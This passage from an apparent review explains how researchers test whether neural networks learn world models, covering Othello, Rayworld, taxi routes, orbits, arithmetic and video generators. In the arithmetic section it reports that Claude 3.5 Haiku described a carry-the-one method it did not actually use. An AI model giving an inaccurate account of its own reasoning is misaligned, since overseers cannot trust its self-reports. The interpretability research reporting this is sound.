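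The version with easier placement and no flipping is more puzzling, because the colours do affect which moves are legal. The inverse map failed when the researchers trained it on positions from every stage of the game. But when they trained it only on positions after 20 moves, it reached +0.86 on edits made at that stage. It also worked at nearby stages when the same player was to move, but failed when the other player was. So the network contains something that can control its predictions, but its form changes from one move to the next. A failed edit therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks a variable.

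Brodjian and colleagues also looked for the layers in which the standard Othello network stores the board. The inverse map worked only when applied after the fourth or fifth of the eight blocks. They then disabled attention to earlier moves from a given block onward. This made almost no difference to predictions when it started at the seventh block, but clearly harmed them when it started at the fifth or earlier. So the network appears to assemble the board in its first five blocks and then compute the legal moves from it.

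### Rayworld

In Rayworld, the environment with two drifting discs, the network receives only the brightness along each ray. The standard version has 128 rays. An edit changes the position of one disc and leaves both velocities unchanged.

A linear probe recovered the discs' positions and velocities well from the network's activations, with a score of 0.872. But editing those activations to move a disc worked poorly, with scores of only −0.10 for pseudoinverse injection and −0.16 for gradient steering. Pseudoinverse injection can change the activations along the probe's direction so that the probe's output is exactly the new position, but the disc in the predicted frame does not move there.

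The inverse map reached +0.59 on the same network. It must do more than retrieve similar examples from its training data, because averaging the activations from the ten most similar examples gave only +0.33. Copying in activations from a run of the network on the edited world's full history gave +0.91, so the later layers can carry an edit through almost perfectly if they receive the right activations.

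Brodjian and colleagues applied the network's output layer directly to the activations after each block to see what they contained. A rough version of the next frame appeared after the third block and most of the final frame after the fifth. The inverse map began to work at about the same depth. The researchers suggest that the network shifts the most recent frames along and then refines the result into the next frame, without computing where the discs are on the two-dimensional field. If so, the inverse map succeeds by writing an approximate picture of the next frame into the network.

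Two further results support this explanation. First, the researchers replaced the exact positions with categories, grouping positions from which a disc would light the same rays. Editing through the probes improved, reaching +0.51 and +0.60 with only five rays. Evenly spaced categories also helped in an eight-ray version, but less than categories based on what the observer sees. Second, they shaded the discs smoothly, so that even a slight movement changed the brightness of the rays. The linear probe's score rose to 0.962, but editing through the probes still failed, so the difficulty is not just that the frames show position too crudely.

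On this evidence, the discs' coordinates are easy to read from the Rayworld network, but the network doesn't use them to make predictions. It therefore seems to fail Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model's variables correspond to parts of the mechanism. The standard Othello network comes closer, at least for the state of the board. The networks' architecture is otherwise the same, so this difference comes from what they learned to predict.

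### Training a network to hold a more useful state

A network that only receives frames of Rayworld from one place can predict the next frame by shifting the last few. This shortcut would not work if the network had to be able to predict the view from somewhere else.

Brodjian and colleagues therefore rendered each frame from a different viewpoint. The network read a frame, then received the next viewpoint and had to draw the next frame using only activations computed before that viewpoint arrived. Those activations had to contain enough information to draw the discs from any viewpoint, which favours a representation of the discs' actual positions.

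In the eight-ray version, the change in training raised the score for pseudoinverse injection from +0.21 to +0.55 and the score for gradient steering from −0.07 to +0.42. Both now met the researchers' standard for success. With 128 rays, the scores rose only to +0.20 and +0.14, still below that standard.

The improvement disappeared when the network could access all the earlier frames after receiving the viewpoint. It could then delay its computation until that point and compute only what the viewpoint required. Showing the network five fixed viewpoints at once didn't help either, even though this made the positions easier to infer. The improvement depended on the network having to commit to a state before it received the viewpoint that determined what it had to predict.

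All these scores measure only the next prediction. A conventional simulator uses its edited state to compute the next state, but a transformer goes back to the original history at every step. In 32 test cases, an edit by the inverse map scored +0.61 on the first frame and −0.63 one step later. By then the history contained one frame showing the disc in its new place and many showing it on its old path, and the predictions followed the older frames.

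The researchers made an edit last by rewriting the history to match it. They calculated where the moved disc would have been in each earlier frame, wrote those states into the network and had it generate a new history. The edited disc then stayed on its new path for the 15 steps they tested. This worked because motion in Rayworld is simple enough to run backwards. Small errors in the rewritten frames could build up over a longer run. All of the results come from one kind of transformer, so a recurrent network, which does carry its state forward, might behave differently.

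### One network, several sets of rules

Each of these networks learned one set of rules, but text and video come from many processes at once. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on equal mixtures of two games to see whether they would keep a separate model of each game.

One variant, NoMidFlip, flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line. In a trapped line of four, classic Othello flips every disc but NoMidFlip leaves the middle two unchanged, so the same moves can lead to different boards. Another variant, DelFlank, removes trapped discs from the board and has a looser placement rule.

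The researchers trained a probe for each game and compared the directions they found. Between classic Othello and NoMidFlip, the average cosine similarity was about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Between classic Othello and DelFlank, it was about 0.67. Even so, a probe trained on classic Othello could be used to edit the networks' internal board in DelFlank almost as well as DelFlank's own probe. The networks evidently represent the board in much the same way in both games.

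They also mixed classic Othello with a version in which the names of the squares were scrambled. The probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation at each layer raised this to 0.98. Randomly shuffled probes reached 0.68 after the same procedure, because a rotation in 512 dimensions is flexible enough to make even meaningless patterns look alike. This makes 0.68 a better baseline than 0.03 for judging the 0.98.

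In a further test that used no probes, the researchers gave the network a classic game and rotated its activations partway through the computation. When they applied the rotation at any layer except the last, the network predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled game almost perfectly.

The two games still need different moves when their boards differ. In the mixture of classic Othello and NoMidFlip, Chawla and colleagues traced how the model handles this to a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers. One component marks the squares where the two boards differ, and the others pass this information to the layers that choose the move. The researchers then edited these components on move sequences that were legal in both games. Before the edits, classic Othello's moves had 48% of the probability given to next moves that were legal in only one game. Editing in one direction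 raised this share to 68%, and editing in the other reduced it to 1%.

This network thus partly separates the state of the board from the choice of rules, as a conventional simulator does. The result was different with DelFlank. Long lists of moves that are legal in both games almost never come from DelFlank. On these lists, the network kept an accurate representation of the classic board, but its representation of the DelFlank board degraded, and a probe recovered that board with only about 67% accuracy. What a network represents evidently depends on how often the representation helps it predict the training data. The experiments cover only pairs of games in equal proportions, whereas ordinary text comes from many unlabelled processes.

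### Fractured representations

Both a network's training data and its training method can affect how it represents something. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture but come from different kinds of search. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces one picture. The researchers can also draw a picture of what each unit inside the network computes.

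One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a project in which people chose pictures they liked and a program produced new ones by changing the networks behind them. Nobody had set out to produce that skull. Kumar and colleagues then used stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, to train another network to draw the same skull. The two networks give the same output for every possible input, but their units compute very different things.

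Two networks can produce the same picture but respond differently when a weight changes. Suppose both draw a valley whose height at position x is |x|. The first computes |x| once and multiplies it by a weight of 1. The second has one unit for the left side and one for the right, each with its own weight of 1. Changing a weight to 2 makes both sides steeper in the first network, so the valley stays symmetrical, but makes only one side steeper in the second.

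Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured when it splits a single concept, such as this symmetry, into disconnected pieces. They call it entangled when changing one thing also changes something unrelated, as when an image generator can't change a person's hair colour without altering the trees behind them. They tested their networks by varying one weight at a time. The Picbreeder networks were far better at varying the underlying concepts in a picture, while those trained by gradient descent showed the disorder the researchers had predicted.

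The comparison shows that the networks differ inside but is weaker evidence about why. Picbreeder made small random changes to its networks, and people chose which results to develop further. This may have favoured networks in which small changes produce sensible new pictures, which is close to what the weight test measures. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the main cause of fractured representations is training towards a single fixed target, and they do not claim that gradient descent always produces them.

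They argue that fractured representations could make large models worse at generalising, creating new things and continuing to learn. For example, if a model handles arithmetic separately in calculus and in physics, learning a better method in one would not improve its arithmetic in the other. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is in language models. *MetaOthello* provides a small counterexample, in which networks trained by gradient descent shared one representation of the board between games.

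Two representations, like the coin processes, can agree on observed data but disagree under an intervention. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes this point about fractured representations in general.

### Do representations converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic, arguing that neural networks increasingly represent data in the same way, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They mainly compare vision models with language models. A vision model might place a photograph of a cat closer to one of a dog than to one of a lorry, and a language model might arrange captions for these photographs in a similar way. These distances become more similar across the two kinds of model as both get larger. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

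One reason to expect this is that large models learn many tasks, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Zhang and colleagues cite the hypothesis as an earlier conjecture of this kind, and their theorem shows that it can hold under certain conditions.

However, two models can match on every distance and still use different variables. Of the two programs that drew a ball, one used its position and size and the other used a rotated pair of variables. Rotation leaves distances unchanged, so models that stored these two pairs would match on every distance, although only one would have a variable for size. Kumar and colleagues' fractured networks raise a similar problem, because matching distances don't show what would happen if somebody changed a weight. So representations could converge in Huh and colleagues' sense and still be fractured.

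Agreement between models is also weaker evidence about reality than it seems. People choose what to photograph and what to write in the caption, so a vision model and a language model may both be learning about those choices. Agreement is hard to measure, too. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, re-examined the evidence by comparing similarity scores with those for randomly paired inputs, such as photographs with the wrong captions. Only agreement above that level counts as evidence of convergence. Shuffled probes scored highly in *MetaOthello*, which shows why such a baseline is necessary.

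Researchers still disagree about what remains after such checks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but reports no consensus on what the representations converge to and finds that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests that some of the conflict arises because researchers apply different criteria for agreement, and two models can meet some but not others. It proves that, for a simple network that compresses and reconstructs data using only linear functions, the training procedure determines whether separate runs produce the same distances between representations. The distances in such a network therefore reflect the training method as well as the data.

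*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection called the disjunction problem. Suppose a unit in a network becomes active for pictures of dogs and for pictures of wolves in snow. It might represent dogs and respond to the wolves by mistake, or it might correctly represent "dogs or wolves in snow". Its correlations with the pictures are the same in both cases, so finding the same pattern in another network would not show which it represents. The paper proposes studying representations through the tasks that systems use them for. The Othello edits are a simple version of this approach, because they show how the network uses the board as well as what its activations correlate with.

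## Whether accurate predictors learn the true rule

A network can represent the state of a process accurately and still be wrong about what can happen next. Researchers have tested networks for this mistake on street maps, planetary orbits and sums, where they know the true rules and can check a network's behaviour against them in detail.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They created millions of routes from records of taxi rides and a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed the origin, the destination and then the direction of each move, such as north or south-west. One training set contained only shortest routes, a second contained routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and a third contained random walks.

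The models did very well by the usual measures. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of intersections were valid, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. Linear probes recovered the taxi's current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to show that a high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a model has learned the rules. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions. They prove that a model with exactly the right set of legal moves in every position has recovered the rules completely, but a model that is nearly always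 right may still be far from recovering them.

They therefore designed two tests that look further ahead:

- Same state, same continuations: two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The model should allow the same continuations after both.
- Different states, different continuations: two routes lead to different states, so some continuations are legal after one route but not after the other. The model should make the same distinctions.

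A turn counts as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%. A pair of routes fails the first test if there is even one disagreement among 30 sampled continuations. The second test measures precision, the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall, the share of real distinctions that the model makes. Both tests resemble Shalizi and Crutchfield's definition of a causal state, except that they compare only which futures are possible, not how probable each one is.

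The researchers also imitated detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal turns chosen at random. The last two columns of the table show the share of routes that were still valid when each turn had a 1% or 10% chance of being replaced.

| Training routes | Same state | Different states, precision | Different states, recall | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
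| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

For the two models trained on efficient routes, the training routes averaged about 38 and 52 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly 32% and 41% of trips would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 and 44 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make these models fail.

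Their low scores on the second test are less surprising. The training data reflected both the street map and a preference for efficient routes, but the test measures only knowledge of the map. Many legal turns never occur on a shortest route, so a model that perfectly matched data from shortest routes would reject those turns.

This explanation doesn't apply to the model trained on random walks. It passed the first test every time when the researchers compared only the next turn, but failed half the time when they compared full continuations. They then wrote a program to draw the map implied by the model's directions. The program used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route required it, but the map still had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional random errors can't account for this, because adding them to correct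 routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

However, this was also the model that coped with detours. Even when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns, 74% of its routes were valid. So an incoherent map doesn't always make a model fragile, at least on this task. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) also points out that a map drawn from a model's outputs cannot show whether the network contains an incoherent map or contains a good map and makes mistakes in locating the taxi on it. The high probe scores don't settle this, since they concern the taxi's position and not the streets.

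The gap between training sets was even wider in Othello. Othello-GPT scored 0.98 on the first test when trained on random legal games, but 0.00 when trained on championship games. Random play probably helps because it covers positions that skilled players avoid. The training objective also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compared four objectives on the taxi data. The best, which involves predicting the network's own next internal state, scored 0.71 on a version of the first test.

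### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of force and motion that also apply to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues investigated whether a transformer that predicts orbits well has learned anything like Newton's laws.

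Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Each token stood for one coordinate of a planet or sun, rounded to one of 7,000 values. On solar systems outside its training data, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from predicting that the planets don't move.

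Kepler's ellipses and Newton's laws give the same orbits here, so accuracy alone can't show which the network learned. The researchers' inductive-bias probe instead tests what the model does when it has to learn something new from very little data:

1. Choose the state that the supposed rule depends on. For Newtonian orbits, this consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
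2. Make up a quantity that depends only on this state, and calculate it for 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on those examples, meaning train it further, so that it predicts the new quantity.
4. Collect the copy's predictions for many other inputs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 100 different quantities, then compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

To illustrate the last step with a simpler case, suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a track of five positions, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model to predict the labels. If the model relies on position, it should predict the same label for both sequences, however the labels were assigned. If it relies on something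 else, such as the last move, its two predictions will often differ. The probe measures whether the predictions agree rather than whether they are correct, because the labels are random and the model may have no way to work out the label of a position missing from the examples.

Every model always predicted a legal next move on this track. The transformer scored only 0.48 for treating sequences with the same position alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different positions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92, perhaps because it keeps a running summary of the sequence, which suits tasks like tracking position.

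The orbit transformer also did poorly. Its fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different Newtonian states, and different predictions for similar ones.

### Five formulas for gravity

The researchers then fine-tuned the orbit model to predict gravity itself. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They gave the model 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

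A larger test used 10,000 simulated systems and covered only the strength of the force. The researchers made it fairly easy by including two observations from every test system in the training data and testing on states close to ones the model had seen. They then summarised the model's predictions with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. On five samples it found five formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave the same search predictions from a simple method that looked up the two most similar known states, it found Newton's law every time.

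Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which is a stronger description than the evidence requires. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned model, and if those predictions follow no simple law, a formula search will probably return a different formula for each sample. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning did not lead the model to Newton's law, but not that the network contains five other laws.

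In an appendix, the researchers tested three large language models whose training text would have included plenty of physics: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" without saying what they were, so the models had to recognise the law from the numbers. This small test of 2025 models doesn't show how well they apply Newton's law when asked for it by name.

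### What the probe found in Othello

The Othello results seem to conflict with the board edits that worked well on Othello-GPT. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 on the probe for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 on the one for distinguishing different boards. A network with no training on Othello games did about as well on the first measure (0.71) and better on the second (0.84).

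Vafa and colleagues suspected that the trained models were grouping boards by which moves they allow next. They divided pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different ones. The transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 when the legal moves were the same. The other four kinds of network showed the same pattern. When they fine-tuned a model to predict the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

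This does not necessarily contradict the earlier experiments. The edits tested how Othello-GPT finds legal moves, whereas the inductive-bias probe tests which features a model relies on after fine-tuning on 100 examples. The set of legal moves may be easier to pick up than the board state that determines it. The probe also used only the first ten moves of the game, in 210 orders.

Pre-training on Othello games helped when the models had more data for a new task. The pre-trained transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs on the board 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Models with better probe scores also tended to do better on such tasks, though the correlation ranged from about 0.46 to 0.97, depending on the task.

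### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit transformer failed because of how the data was presented to it. They identify three changes that lead a transformer to learn a better model of the orbits.

The first concerns the 7,000 tokens for each coordinate. A network starts with a random list of numbers for every token, so it has to learn from the data which tokens represent nearby positions. In the original trained model, Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86. When they plotted the model's version of a circular orbit, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map of space can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

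They measured how the map's quality depends on the number of tokens by training small transformers on sine waves:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of possible values for the coordinate and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Doubling V therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. In runs with V at 7,000, as in the original study, the benefits of extra data eventually shrank, but cutting V to 128 improved the map dramatically.

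Using the coordinates themselves as inputs removes the need to learn a map, but small errors then grow as the model generates an orbit step by step. Some of the simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this with their second change, adding random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle inaccurate inputs. With the right amount of noise, models using continuous coordinates outperformed those using tokens at every data size. Models using tokens could still do better on large data sets if the noise was left out, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues had found that tokens worked better.

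The resulting model predicted well, but still did not represent force precisely. The third change was to shorten the context, the stretch of past positions that the network can use. In Newtonian mechanics, two recent positions and the current acceleration are enough to find the next position approximately:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + (Δt)² × acceleration,

where Δt is the time between observations. Suppose a planet follows a circle of radius 1 around the sun, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. It is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull moves it 0.04 inwards, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

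With a longer history, the network can use geometry. Every point (x, y) on an ellipse with the sun at its focus satisfies r = p − ax − by, where r is the distance to the sun and p, a and b are constants for that orbit. Three past positions are enough to solve for the constants. The network could then follow the curve without calculating a force, though it would also have to work out how fast the planet moves along it.

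Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity. The table gives the approximate R² of the probes.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given two positions seems to use something close to Newton's method, and the network given 100 seems to use something close to Kepler's. But part of the force result has a simpler explanation. Rearranging the formula for the next position gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. A linear probe could compute that sum from any activations that contain the two inputs and a good prediction, even if the network never calculated a force. The strength of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so the high score for strength is better evidence that the network calculates a force. As in Rayworld, a probe alone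 cannot show whether the networks use either quantity, and Liu and colleagues did not test this.

Their simulation was also simpler than the original, with a single planet and the same solar mass in every system. In the original study the sun's mass varied tenfold, so a model would need at least three past positions, not two, to work out how strongly the sun pulls. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the inductive-bias probe, so it is unclear whether their force-based model would pass it.

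Even so, their experiment clearly shows that a designer's choice can determine what a network learns. The researchers trained both networks on the same kind of orbits and steered them towards ellipses or forces by changing how much of the past each could use. They had to know some Newtonian mechanics to choose two positions. Limiting a network to two positions is a much weaker hint than building in Newton's laws of motion, as earlier researchers had done to recover the law of gravity with a neural network, but someone studying an unknown process might not know which hint to give.

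On these orbits, the networks with longer contexts made smaller errors but represented force less precisely, so selecting the most accurate model would not have found the one with the more precise representation. Fitting an ellipse to many points averages out noise, which a calculation from two points cannot do. This result is some evidence against Sutskever's argument that predicting well enough requires understanding what produced the data.

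Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would do better far outside its training data. One example would be a rocket pushing the planet onto a new orbit. A model that uses two positions would need only two observations after the push. A model that fits one ellipse to 100 positions would be combining points from two orbits, and its predictions could be wrong until the old points dropped out of its context.

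### How language models add

Unlike Newton's law in the orbit data, the rules of addition are written out many times in the text that language models learn from. A language model might therefore learn to add by the textbook method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any working.

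They found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so combining the paths gives the right answer without carrying a 1.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to develop its own way of calculating them. Because the model describes a procedure that it did not use, its explanation is poor evidence about how it calculates, even when the answer and the explanation are both arithmetically correct.

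The two methods should produce different errors, as with the slide rule and the child's times tables. A child who forgets to carry will get 36 + 59 wrong by ten, but not 31 + 52, which needs no carrying. A model that combines a rough estimate with a last digit could be wrong by ten on either sum if its estimate were off by more than 5.

The last-digit path includes features, which are patterns of activity that the researchers could match to a recognisable property. One is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is also active outside ordinary sums, for example when the model predicts the publication year of volume 36 of a journal by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers swapped this feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the model uses the feature.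 The result is also some evidence against Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that a model might learn arithmetic separately in each subject, at least for this part of addition.

Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of its findings may come from the method itself. But research on other language models points to a similar division of labour. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises findings that GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Phi-2 represent numbers with waves of different lengths. Long waves give the approximate size of an answer, and short ones are useful for properties that repeat, such as the last digit. Later work described the representation as a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

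If the spring makes one full turn for every ten numbers, a number's height along the spring gives its size and its angle gives its last digit. The angle for 36 is six tenths of a turn, and the angle for 59 is nine tenths. Adding them gives one and a half turns, which is the same angle as half a turn, the position for 5. Adding the heights gives the approximate total.

Adding angles is an exact way to add on a clock, where the numbers start again after reaching the top. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model learned this method from pictures that stood for numbers. In the simplest version of the task, each number always had the same picture. The model's activations contained the products needed for the identity

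cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

with the right signs, and the matching products for sin(a + b). The data alone led this network to an exact rule, although it isn't the one that most people use to tell the time.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) sorts individual neurons in language models by the simple rules they seem to follow, such as favouring answers between 4 and 6 or answers with a particular pattern of digits. No single rule can do arithmetic, but many together can single out the right answer. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics". This description is less tidy than Anthropic's but compatible with it, since a rough range and a last digit are both heuristics of this kind. The two differ partly in level of detail, because many neuron-level rules can still add up to an orderly method at a higher level.

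A mixture of heuristics can reach very high accuracy and still fail on rare sums. In 44,445 + 55,555, a carry from the last digit passes through every other column. If all the digits are random, this happens in only about one in 22,000 five-digit sums, so a network that got all of those wrong and everything else right would still be more than 99.99% accurate. Carries do cause errors in practice. According to *Close enough?*, research on sums with about ten digits found that errors tend to be off by one, because noise pushes the network's internal signal for a carry across the boundary between two digits.

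As with the orbits, a network's method for adding depends on how its designers present the data. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, how the software divides numbers into tokens determines whether the wave-like representations appear. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the network's representations depend partly on chance and on the algorithm that adjusts its weights. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) reports that the choice of tasks also matters, because a transformer that learns subtraction as well comes to use some of its addition components for both.

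## How far video generators follow physical laws

Unlike the orbit transformers, which received the planets' positions as numbers, a video generator receives only pixels, so it has to identify the objects as well as learn how they move. OpenAI introduced its video generator Sora in February 2024 with a technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators*. The report called scaling up such models, by training larger networks on more video, a promising path towards simulators of the physical world.

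The argument for this claim resembles Sutskever's argument about text. The position of a thrown ball in the next frame depends on gravity, so a network that learns about gravity can predict the frame better. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying assumption that predicting frames implicitly teaches a model the causal structure of physical reality. Generated videos give this assumption some support. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) credits Sora, Google's Veo and other leading generators with emergent physical coherence. It also warns that when an apple falls in a generated video, the model may only be following the text prompt.

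Motamed and colleagues (2026) object in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* that a model trained only on videos can't try things out, as a child does with toys, and so can hardly distinguish causes from correlations. This is the same problem as with the two coins. But videos, like text, record many interventions, such as people pushing, dropping and pouring things, and only experiments can show how much physics a network learns from them.

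### Balls and squares

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran what they describe as the first systematic study of this question. They simulated three simple two-dimensional scenes: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling along a parabola. They trained diffusion transformers, the kind of network behind Sora, from scratch on up to 3 million of these videos. Each model then received the first three frames of a new video, enough to work out the velocities, and generated the rest.

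For the ball at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters had an average velocity error of 0.012 when the ball's speed and size were within the training range. This is almost perfect, since measuring the velocity in a correct video gives an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce the out-of-range error, which for a smaller model was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. The rule is about as simple as a physical law can be, since the ball moves as far in each step as in the last, and the same rule holds at every speed.

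In another experiment, the researchers trained a model only on balls with slow speeds (1.0 to 1.25) and fast speeds (3.75 to 4.0). When the first frames showed a ball moving at a speed in between, its speed in the generated video tended to drift towards one of the two training ranges. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the model handled most of the missing speeds correctly. Similarly, in collisions, errors stayed small for combinations of speeds that training examples surrounded and became large beyond them.

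The models also changed the objects themselves. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model that received three frames of a blue ball immediately turned it into a blue square. It also turned red squares into red balls, and these changes occurred in all 1,400 test cases. Kang and colleagues tested other pairs of properties against each other and found that the models preserved colour most strongly, then size, then velocity, then shape.

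*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model: A Physical Law Perspective* concludes that the models imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. This fits most of the paper's results, but it is unclear what "closest" means. In one experiment, the training balls moved left or right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, and some slower balls that started out moving right suddenly turned round. A ball moving right at 1.0 is closer to the nearest rightward training velocity (a difference of 1.5) than to the nearest leftward one (3.5). A model that copied the example with the closest velocity would never reverse the ball, so if the models were copying, they must have used some other measure of similarity. The colour experiment can also be explained without copying, because every blue object in the training videos was a square, which fits a general rule that colour determines shape.

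The model did better with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and hit one another. Each video contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, which allows 70 combinations, and they kept ten for testing. When the model had trained on only six combinations, human judges found 67% of its videos of the new ones physically implausible. This fell to 18% with 30 training combinations and 10% with 60. The researchers credit the greater variety, but the number of training videos also rose tenfold. The extra videos may explain some of the improvement, although they had not helped with unfamiliar speeds. The judges assessed only whether a video looked plausible, so the videos they accepted could still show the wrong outcome.

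### Comparing generators with real recordings

Kang and colleagues trained their models only on simulated shapes. Developers test general-purpose generators on real footage, often with the Physics-IQ benchmark, which Motamed and colleagues built from 66 physical experiments. The experiments cover the mechanics of solids and fluids, heat, optics and magnetism, and include falling dominoes and a teapot turning in front of a mirror. The team filmed each experiment twice from three angles. An image-to-video model receives a text description and a single frame, and must generate the next five seconds.

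The score comes from four comparisons between the generated video and the recording. For the first three, a program marks the pixels that change from one frame to the next, then divides the area marked in both videos by the area marked in either. The first covers only where movement occurs, the second where and when, and the third where and how much. The fourth is the average squared difference between the two videos' pixels.

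Even two recordings of the same experiment differ slightly, so the benchmark uses the second take as a standard. If the movement in a generated video has an overlap of 0.3 with the first take, and the second take has an overlap of 0.6, the generated video scores 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 on that component. In the revised version, Physics-IQ Verified, a video's score is the average of its four component scores, each capped at 1. A model that scores 45% may therefore have got part of the movement right in nearly all the experiments, rather than passing 45% of them.

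Rädsch and colleagues produced the revised version after finding problems in the original that had little to do with physics. Of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After they corrected both and changed how the score combines its parts, four of the 15 pairs among six models changed order, and Wan 2.2, an open model from China, fell from first to third. Better prompts helped Sora 2 most, partly because the original ones had often led it to move the camera.

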